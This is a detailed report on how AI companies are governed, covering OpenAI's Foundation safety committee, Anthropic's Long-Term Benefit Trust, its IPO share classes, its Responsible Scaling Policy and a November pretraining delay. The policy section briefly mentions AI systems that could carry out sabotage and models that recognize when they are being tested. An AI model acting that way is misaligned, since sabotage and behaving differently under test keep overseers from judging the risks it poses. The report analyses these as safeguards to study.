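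The Foundation has a way to fix this. Under the California agreement, the company must give the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision if the two disagree about how much. The committee could ask for a few full-time analysts with access to the models. Employees on loan from the company would know its systems well, but they would eventually return to working for the managers whose work they had been checking.

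The committee would also depend much less on briefings from executives if outside testers could take their findings straight to it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how, in November, the company began letting people from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work inside it to assess its models and safeguards.

### The Ben & Jerry's comparison

In a paper comparing OpenAI with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School argue that a body like the Foundation could do serious damage, including to its own cause (described in Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

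When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. The board's members chose their own successors and could override Unilever on matters related to the mission. For two decades, any disagreements stayed private. In 2021, the board announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract.

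Opponents of the decision organized boycotts, and seven American states sold Unilever investments worth almost $1 billion. Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week and more than a fifth over six months, although the longer fall could have had many causes. In 2022 Unilever bypassed the board and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, so the directors' decision led to the opposite of what they wanted. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

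Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's 2023 crisis. The directors thought Altman couldn't be trusted to run a safe company, but he ended up in charge and most of them left. Fried argues that the 2025 restructuring did little to constrain their successors. He doesn't expect the present directors to do "anything crazy," but says a company's structure has to work for decades, under people who haven't been chosen yet.

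The comparison is fair as a warning about practical power. Both boards had strong legal rights over a business that other people funded, and both used them in a sudden, public way that their opponents could punish. But Unilever owned Ben & Jerry's and could sell the Israeli rights itself. The OpenAI Foundation has no parent company. It appoints OpenAI's directors and must approve any sale of the company's main assets, so investors would find it much harder to bypass.

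The committee's ordinary work is also less contentious than dismissing a chief executive or leaving a market. Delaying a model costs money, but customers can keep using the old one, and investors have their own reasons to avoid a disaster. The two delays that Kolter described apparently caused no revolt. A demand to withhold a flagship model for a year would test Fried's argument much better.

For now, the Foundation seems more likely to challenge the company too little than to challenge it recklessly. Ben & Jerry's directors were willing to defy Unilever, whereas most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they are meant to control. Fried told Gioino that all the board members who cared about safety had left. That claim was hard to reconcile with Kolter's role even in June, and it is less accurate now that Christiano has been appointed.

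Fried also predicts that if the structure makes it hard to sell OpenAI's shares to the public at a good price, the company may ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement. OpenAI expects to go public in 2027 or sooner. California's agreement can end only if both sides consent in writing, so the committee's powers may depend on whether an elected attorney general is willing to refuse such a request.

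## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has tried to keep its supervisors off its board, whereas most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they supervise. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has seats for five trustees, who own no shares in the company but can choose and remove most of its directors. The trustees' appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, but one appointee resigned the next month. In November Anthropic sold shares to the public under a new structure. The trust can still choose most directors, but the seven co-founders hold a majority of the votes on nearly all other shareholder matters, and the founders and employees together can apparently overrule the trust.

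### How the trust works

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic can put safety ahead of profit, but its directors would normally answer to shareholders, most of whom want to make money. Anthropic created the trust in 2023 to give directors a reason to balance profit against the public interest, especially in decisions whose consequences "reach far beyond Anthropic."

After a round of fundraising that year, the company amended its charter to create Class T stock, a special kind of share that only the trust holds. Outside lawyers who worked on the design explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that this stock lets the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors. The trustees must use this power to ensure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission of developing AI responsibly for humanity's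 long-term benefit. Like the directors, they have to balance the two.

If the trustees neglect this duty, the company can enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. All of them have a financial interest in Anthropic. At OpenAI, by contrast, California's attorney general can enforce the 2025 agreement on the public's behalf.

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect future trustees themselves, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a guide by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. Schuett and colleagues recommend much the same method for ethics boards. A drawback of short terms is that a trustee who often disagrees with the other four could lose the seat within a year.

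Under the charter in force just before the public offering, Anthropic also had to tell the trust in advance about certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else or a majority of the company's shares. The trustees couldn't forbid these actions themselves, but the notice gave them time to ask their directors to.

The trustees can give advice and choose directors, who can stop a decision if enough of them agree. A trustee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release therefore has to persuade either the executives or a majority of the board. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), Anthropic denied in its share filing that the trustees had any authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal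 report, overstates the trust's power when it describes an opaque trust that can stop the company's decisions.

### Late appointments

Anthropic had promised that the trust would elect a majority of the company's board by September 2027. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who reviewed the trust's record in 2026, answered "Kinda" to his own question of whether it really had.

The trust seems to have had the right to elect a majority of the board for about 17 months before it did so. The last step in the phased increase came in November 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, an automated check of facts about AI companies. The trustees chose Jay Kreps, a technology executive, in 2024 and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. In 2026 they added Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. When Anthropic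 announced Narasimhan's appointment on April 14, it said that directors chosen by the trust were now a majority.

Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. The trustees still hadn't replaced him in early October.

The delays may be justified, because few people have the experience to direct a company of Anthropic's size, the time to do it, and no ties to a competitor. A bad director could also do more harm than an empty seat. But only the trustees, not Anthropic's investors or executives, could fill these seats. The trust took 17 months to build a majority, so it can't rely on having one when an urgent decision comes up.

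### Three votes against three

The vacancy mattered because of how the board's seven seats were divided. This was the position in early October 2026, before the public offering:

| Who elected the directors | Directors | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Common shareholders | Dario Amodei (chief executive) and Daniela Amodei (president) | 2 |
| Preferred shareholders, who were investors with special rights | Yasmin Razavi | 1 |
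| The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan | 3 |
| The trust | Vacant | 0 |

If the trust's three directors had voted to delay a model and the other three had voted to release it, the vote would have been tied. Under the charter, the chief executive broke ties as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. Dario Amodei would in effect have voted twice, and Anthropic would have released the model.

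With the fourth seat filled, the trust's directors could have passed the delay by four votes to three if all four agreed. If one of them had sided with the Amodeis and Razavi, the delay would have failed by the same margin. Such a split is quite likely in a hard case, because the trust's directors owe their duties to the company and don't take instructions from the trustees. The trustees can remove a director who disappoints them, but if a model has already been released, the removal can only affect later decisions.

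In a vote to dismiss Dario Amodei, he would presumably have had a conflict of interest and lost his tie-breaking vote. But a tied motion normally fails, so a tie would still have left him in his job.

This is a worst case, since the Amodeis and Razavi might not have voted together, and the trustees could have filled the empty seat in a crisis if they had a candidate ready. Still, the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 also had six members, and a single changed vote would have kept him in his job.

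The public offering preserved the trust's right to a board majority. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, provides that directors elected by the trust will be a majority of the board's *authorized* members. Authorized seats include empty ones, so the trust's directors may not be a majority of those serving at a given time.

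### What the public offering changed

The offering closed on November 20, according to Anthropic (2026). Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $94 billion. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) cites a press estimate that valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion.

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Financial stake |
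|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and others | Most shareholder matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | The same matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The trust | The election and removal of most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

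The single Class F share's votes can't be diluted by issuing more ordinary stock. The co-founders decide together how to vote it. If they can't reach a majority, its votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have been members of their company for 90 days. The trust's single Class T share doesn't expire.

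The founders' voting power is much larger than their financial stake. Each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stock. If they all did, they would together own about 2% of the company but still have a majority of the general votes. Dario Amodei has also acquired the right to vote the shares of two charities (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

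Founders often keep control by issuing more than one class of stock, as nearly half the technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had done. Anthropic's founders, however, share control with a trust that elects most of the board. The founders' votes normally decide the remaining seats, so together the trust and the founders can elect every director. The investors have therefore lost the seat that Razavi filled on their behalf.

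This protects the trust from impatient investors. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example of what the structure is meant to prevent. He said Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong owner for a public forum, but his offer was so high that they had a duty to accept it. A PBC's directors can consider more than the price. At Anthropic, a hostile buyer who acquired every Class A share on the market would still have trouble electing even one director.

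It does much less to protect the trust from the founders. Before the offering, trustees who wanted to slow the company down might have had to overcome opposition from two founders and an investor. Now the other directors will normally owe their seats to the founders, who also run the company. This may be better than giving an investor a vote if the founders are as committed to safety as they say, but the trust was supposed to be useful even if they are not.

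According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, the board will divide into three groups of similar size after the founders' special share has gone, and members will serve three-year terms. This makes it harder to take over the board quickly, but also makes directors less responsive to shareholders. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone who isn't bound by its mission obtains the Class T stock, in which case the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

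Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the trust has so much power over its board. Controlled companies don't need a fully independent committee to nominate directors, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The trust's power is meant to check the executives, but here it also allows an executive to help choose directors.

The board has also set up a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust chose both directors, so the founders don't control the committee. Neither has a background in AI research, whereas OpenAI's equivalent committee includes two AI researchers. Narasimhan's experience is still relevant, because a drug company has to show that a product is safe enough before selling it, and its chief executive should know how staff can present test results too favorably.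 But he also has to run Novartis.

### Who can override the trust

The Trust's right to elect directors to Anthropic's board gives it little power if others can easily take that right away. The rules on who can take it away have changed several times.

According to Longterm Wiki, an earlier version of the charter allowed the provisions on the trust to be changed in two ways. From November 2025, one required the support of 75% of the founders' voting common stock, and the other required 85% of the voting power. The thresholds had been lower until then. Anthropic had planned for them to rise as the trust gained power, because it expected design mistakes to be more likely at first and the stakes to be higher later.

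By early October 2026, this override was no longer in the charter. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other share classes. So loops assumed that any way to end the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, which was secret at the time.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a long commentary on the October filing, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees." Making this possible seems to be one purpose of Class E stock, which Anthropic says carries votes on "certain limited matters." Public investors can't overrule the trust by themselves in a general shareholder vote, because all Class A holders together never have more than 49.9% of the votes. Amazon and Google can't make up the difference with their Class N shares, which ordinarily have no votes.

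Mowshowitz's summary doesn't give the share of employees whose votes are required. If a bare majority is enough, popular founders could probably overrule the trust within days, but if it takes 85%, a fairly small group of employees who agreed with the trustees could prevent that. The rule should be in the charter and the trust agreement, both of which Anthropic included in its filing.

Whatever the number, Anthropic has created a legal procedure for executives and staff to act together, as they did at OpenAI in 2023 to bring Altman back. This is probably better than a mass resignation, because people can vote without destroying the company, and some of them may vote with the trust. Employees also know more than public shareholders about whether a safety concern is real.

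They have personal interests in the trust's decisions, however. Class E stock has no financial value, but many employees own other Anthropic shares, which could lose value if the trust held back an important product. They also work for the founders. Rijo reported that employees who join a rival lose their voting stock. This keeps competitors from gaining influence over the trust, but it also takes the vote away from people who leave for another AI company because they think Anthropic has become reckless.

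### Failsafe or fatal weakness?

Critics in the AI safety community suggested early on that the trust might be powerless. Anthropic had said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but it hadn't published the trust agreement or said how large that majority had to be. They argued that if a few investors and founders held most of the votes, those people might be able to abolish the trust quickly, and that the public had little reason to rely on the trust because it couldn't rule this out.

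The critics were right that information was missing, but they had not shown that the trust was powerless. The thresholds of 75% and 85% suggest that an override would have been difficult without the founders' support. But the founders are the people the trust most needs to be able to resist, and their support would have made an override much easier.

Lawyers writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance defended the shareholders' power as "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. There is a good case for a failsafe because the trustees choose their own successors, have no money at stake, and don't face an election by anyone outside the group. They could become incompetent, fall under a competitor's influence, or use the company to promote an unrelated cause. Without an override, nobody could do much about it except sue. Investors would also have been less willing to invest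 in a company that five people they didn't know could ruin, and Anthropic needed their money to train its models.

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, the Harvard scholars who compared OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, also prefer Anthropic's approach, Fortune (2026) reported. They wrote before the public offering and preferred this approach because they understood that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. Investors with that formal power would have less reason to bypass the trust the way Unilever bypassed the Ben & Jerry's board. Fried and Reiter thought the conflict between profit and the mission would remain.

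The weakness of this argument is that shareholders are most tempted to override the trust when it is doing its job. If directors chosen by the trustees blocked a dangerous but very profitable model, shareholders would lose a lot of money and have a strong motive to override the trust. A high voting threshold helps because it lets voters remove trustees who almost everyone thinks have failed, while protecting those who have merely annoyed investors. But this works only if the voters have different interests, and when founders and employees agree that a launch should go ahead, their interests may not differ enough.

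A delay would make the failsafe safer. For example, an override could take effect six months after the vote, or sooner if a court found that the trustees had broken their duties. Directors chosen by the trustees could still stop an urgent release in the meantime, and shareholders could still replace a bad trust. The drawback is that trustees who had lost the confidence of the rest of the company would keep their powers for those six months.

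### Secrecy and expertise

Less than three weeks before the filing, loops complained that the trust agreement was still private and that the trust didn't have to file any public documents. A separate voting agreement was also private. The trust appeared to be a party to it, so the agreement might have restricted whom the trustees could appoint. loops argued that the public had a right to know who controlled a company whose charter commits it to benefiting humanity.

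Anthropic answered the main complaint on October 26, when it published the trust agreement in one of the 33 exhibits to its share filing. Outsiders can now check what the trustees may do and who may stop them. But the trust had existed for three years by then, and Anthropic published the agreement only when it wanted to sell shares to the public.

The trustees' actions are still much harder to follow than their powers. When Anthropic announced that Liddell was joining the board, it didn't say that the trust had chosen him. loops inferred this by elimination, because it was known who had filled every other seat. The omission is small, but appointing directors is the trust's most important job, and outsiders shouldn't have to work out when it has done so.

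Turnover among trustees has also been fast. Only one of the original five, the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still a trustee in October 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had joined, but by October he was no longer listed as a trustee. Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, in July. The Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The fourth trustee was Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and the fifth seat was empty.

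New trustees can bring fresh judgment, and those who serve briefly are less likely to befriend management. But trustees need time to learn how an AI company works and which executives answer candidly. Half the trustees who would oversee Anthropic's first months as a public company had served less than four months when it filed to go public. Kahn expected the offering to put more pressure on the whole structure.

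Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety, although Anthropic describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The membership supports his view, since none of the four trustees is mainly known for work on making AI safe. Stubbs can presumably follow a technical argument, as she advises the government on national security as a member of JASON, a group of scientists. Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees, is an AI safety expert, and he now sits on OpenAI's safety committee.

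The present membership is defensible. A trustee's main task is to choose directors, which requires judging people well more than reading test results. Bernanke has led a powerful institution through a crisis, which few AI researchers have done. Daniela Amodei said he would help the company anticipate how AI affects workers and economies, which is also part of its mission.

But trustees without technical expertise depend heavily on what others tell them. If Anthropic's managers said a model was safe and a few of the company's researchers disagreed, the trustees would have to decide whom to believe before they could decide whether to replace a director. Shah, Fontaine and Stubbs also have demanding jobs elsewhere. An AI safety expert among the five trustees, or a technical adviser who worked only for the trust, would help a good deal.

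### What a refusal would look like

The mildest way for the trustees to resist the company would be to advise against a plan in private. If that failed, they could take their concerns to the directors they had chosen, who could propose that the board delay a release or replace an executive. The trustees could also remove those directors and appoint others more willing to object. As a last resort, they could criticize Anthropic in public or resign.

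Only the mildest of these appears to be on record. The trustees reportedly advised Anthropic to limit the release of Mythos, one of its most capable models, and Anthropic did restrict access. This is encouraging because the trustees were evidently involved in a major release decision before it was final. But they gave advice rather than refusing the release, and the company may already have been planning to restrict the model when it heard from them. Kolter's testimony about the two delays at OpenAI is stronger evidence of influence.

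There is no known case in which the trust removed a director or its directors outvoted the founders. Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model doesn't count, because the chief executive announced it himself. The trust may have prevented confrontations by choosing directors whom the executives respect, or executives may have dropped some plans because they expected objections. The trust and the founders may also agree about most things. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly."

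The trustees do have a regular opportunity to disagree in public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress in areas such as AI safety and the sharing of AI's benefits, then ends with a commentary from the trust. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei wrote that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith." Anthropic plans to publish a similar report every year, so readers will see whether the trustees ever write that the company has fallen short. The trustees have only a couple of pages in a document the company produces, but that would be enough room for a clear objection.

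A serious refusal would also test whether the trust had the practical power that OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023. Anthropic has more than one supplier, whereas OpenAI depended on Microsoft, but some of Anthropic's contracts tie funding to growth. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on whether Anthropic meets revenue targets, and the chipmaker Broadcom has committed $42 billion in notes to cover rent on Anthropic's chips, Rijo reported. If the trust's directors withheld a flagship model for a year, Anthropic could lose revenue and then some of the funding it needs to replace it. Google could therefore put pressure on the board without needing any votes.

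Some people who want the trust to succeed have suggested ways to prepare for such a conflict. One is to give the trust more full-time staff, including someone with a technical background who works for the trustees, owns no Anthropic shares and can't be fired by the company. Another is for Dario Amodei to tell employees that he wouldn't maneuver against the board or the trust if they tried to remove him, and that employees shouldn't either.

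The second suggestion is easy to carry out, but a chief executive who believed that the trustees were about to wreck the company might find reasons to break the promise. Staff would be more useful, because they could help long before anyone tried to dismiss him. They could read the safety tests for Anthropic's next model, talk to the researchers who ran them, and tell the trustees about a problem while there was still time to fill an empty seat on the board.

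## Written safety policies as decision procedures

Trustees and safety committees can intervene in a decision only if they learn about it in time, and companies write safety frameworks partly to make sure they do. A framework sets out in advance which model capabilities call for which safeguards, and who decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Twelve developers had published one by late 2025. Anthropic's, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from 2023. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to stop, regardless of what its competitors did, if its own safeguards fell behind, but it still delayed its next model that November.

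### How a framework makes people stop and think

A framework settles part of the argument about a product before the product exists. The company picks a *threshold*, such as the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, and tests its models to see whether any has reached it. If one has, staff write a report on the danger and the safeguards. Named people read the report, decide whether to go ahead, and must tell others what they decided.

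Each part of a written safety policy removes an excuse for a bad decision. Without a threshold, a team that has just built an impressive model can decide that the danger begins at a slightly higher level of capability. Without a test, people with doubts have only their impressions to go on, like the testers who thought OpenAI's GPT-4o update felt off. A written report lets later readers compare its conclusions with what happened. If two people have to sign it, neither can claim to have thought someone else was responsible. If the directors receive a copy, managers can't easily hide a bad decision from them.

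The best example of a threshold at work is the rule that made OpenAI slow down its Astra model in August 2026. The rule took effect while the evidence was still uncertain, which is when a manager with a launch date is most likely to carry on. But a framework covers only the dangers the company anticipated, and the company can change it.

### Anthropic's procedure

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8. It covers only catastrophic risks and has four thresholds. The first two concern chemical and biological weapons. One covers models that help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the other covers models that could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. The third threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. The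 fourth covers models that automate research, especially AI research.

The automation threshold shows how hard it is to write such a rule. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Anthropic would also apply the threshold if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible cause. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one, and yearly gains multiply. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, the combined gain is ninefold, so doubled speed would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year.

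In July Anthropic clarified that the doubling rule wouldn't apply if overall progress stayed steady or slowed, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. That is defensible, because Anthropic is concerned about runaway acceleration. But it means that a company could hand over much of its research to AI without triggering the rule.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models, which goes through these steps:

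1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Other employees look for weak methods and missing evidence. Outside experts usually comment too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report with the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with developing or deploying the models.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
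5. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on a *marginal risk* argument, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

A marginal risk argument is the claim that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose the same danger. Anthropic might argue, for example, that its model's skill at virology matters little when two rivals sell models that are just as skilled. Any developer in a close race will find this argument tempting, so it makes sense to require more signatures when a developer relies on it.

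The Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee who implements the policy. The officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions, checks major contracts against the policy, receives reports of violations, and interprets the policy. The policy doesn't specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, so it is unclear whether the officer can veto a decision. Because the officer's interpretation covers the rule about marginal risk, the officer and the chief executive have considerable influence over whether the board votes on their decision, which it might reject.

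Under the policy, the trustees can themselves refuse to approve a marginal risk argument, a power they don't have under the company's charter. Since April they have also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. But the directors can change the policy without the trust's consent, as long as they consult it first.

In ordinary cases, the board and the trustees hear about a decision only after the chief executive and the officer have made it. Not every model comes with a new Risk Report. If Anthropic determines that a model it is using internally poses much greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The next Risk Report then reviews the decision to use the model. That review may improve later decisions, but it can't undo what the model has already done.

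Outside review has a similar gap. It is compulsory only if both a model has crossed the automation threshold and the public version of the report omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research center GovAI, calls that threshold a very high bar. Reviewers get 30 days to comment, so they may finish after the decision.

Employees may be a better check. At least 200 of them receive the complete report, and the rest of the staff with ordinary clearance receive a version with few deletions. Until July, Anthropic had promised the complete version to everyone with ordinary clearance. The employees who receive it know the models well and could still raise many objections, although their shares or their wish to keep their jobs may discourage them.

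Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August shows how detailed such assessments can be. The part on whether Anthropic's models might work against the company rests on eight numbered claims, such as that severe and pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is "very unlikely." It then lists ways the assessment could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Claude may be good at finding gaps in an argument, but it is not a disinterested reviewer here because it is Anthropic's own model.

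### The promise Anthropic dropped

Before February 24, 2026, Anthropic's promise was simpler. The company would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, if a model needed safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic would act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. If it couldn't, it had committed to holding back even if its competitors went ahead.

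Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this with two sets of measures. Anthropic plans to carry out the first set regardless of what other companies do. The second is a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will argue for these but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

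Critics can fairly ask why Anthropic gave up the promise before keeping it had become dangerous. The best answer is that if the company had waited until it had a finished model and a rival was about to launch, it would have struggled to think clearly about the change and to convince outsiders of its reasons.

The timing is still somewhat suspicious. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Anthropic added that it was getting harder to rule this out with confidence, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. The company was therefore close to facing further requirements under the old policy when it replaced it. But on the day of the announcement, Anthropic also published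 a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although the threshold didn't oblige it to.

Anthropic's remaining commitment to stop depends on its competitors. If it has a model that crosses the automation threshold, and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its rivals at that level have contained the risk, it will match their precautions and delay if necessary. Neither rule covers the most likely situation, a close race in which no developer is sure how careful the others are.

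Some people felt misled about how firmly Anthropic had committed to its responsible scaling policy. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment and told the commenter to hold the company to it. The commitment was always voluntary, and the published policy always allowed revisions. But if a company can withdraw a promise when it expects keeping it to become burdensome, outsiders can't rely on that promise in the cases that matter most.

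In return, the rewrite requires Anthropic to acknowledge when its models pose serious risks, even if it argues that other companies' models make its own contribution small. GovAI points out that the company can also use the reports to signal that it considers the industry's overall risk unacceptably high, even as it proceeds. An honest warning of that kind is worth more than the old promise only if Anthropic would have broken that promise, and nobody can now find out whether it would have.

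### The delay in November

In April, Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought fit. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that the company had used that freedom to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. The company needed time to improve both, especially the protection of the model's weights against theft. Amodei wrote that Anthropic did not make the decision in response to an incident or a credible concern that one had occurred. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports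 that the company would extend the delay if necessary.

Besides delaying pretraining of its next frontier Claude model, Anthropic moved over 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

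The company also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Without such a wait, a company can immediately use each new model to develop its successor, and may train several generations before anyone understands the first. But Anthropic will have to judge for itself which models advance the frontier and which research counts. For example, an engineer who asks a new model to fix a bug in the training software is arguably using it to help build the next one.

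*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that capabilities must advance more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejects a complete pause as "infeasible and undesirable," arguing that AI has great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build it first. Amodei hopes instead that competitors will copy Anthropic's precautions, in what he calls a "race to the top." When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few people have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

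This may well work for precautions that help with recruiting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises the more basic objection that Anthropic sets an example on safety while racing toward superintelligence, and so draws competitors into both races. He thinks that is a bad bargain if the safest company's precautions are still inadequate.

It is unclear how much the written policy contributed to the delay. Amodei presented the delay as a proactive decision. But Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy just before its public offering. If the activation and the delay are connected, a rule may have started a discussion that led to the delay. The 14-day wait is not one of the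 policy's rules. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of the policy as the latest on December 2.

The delay shows that Anthropic can hold back a model without having promised to. Amodei also described a race in which leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The policy's remaining commitments don't cover that situation, so the company seems to have done more than its rules required. But Amodei could have decided not to delay the model, and a future chief executive might choose differently.

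### What the delay buys

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project used a mathematical model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate how much these steps would slow AI down. In this model, the delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although the forecasters think this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

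A six-week delay in starting training sets Anthropic back by only a few days because its staff can keep improving their methods through December. The model they start training in January should be somewhat better than the one they would have started in November.

The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it recurs with each new AI model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to calculate how much the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence. It also tests a 60-day wait, because Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

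| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI automates nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Even the longer wait has a modest effect, because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had argued in September that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals wouldn't add that much time. Both sets of figures come from the same underlying model, so their rough agreement doesn't confirm either. Lifland also stresses that the range of possible results is wide.

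Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was much less polite. After the September essay, he had compared Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he revised the comparison so that the driver proposes slowing only to 85.

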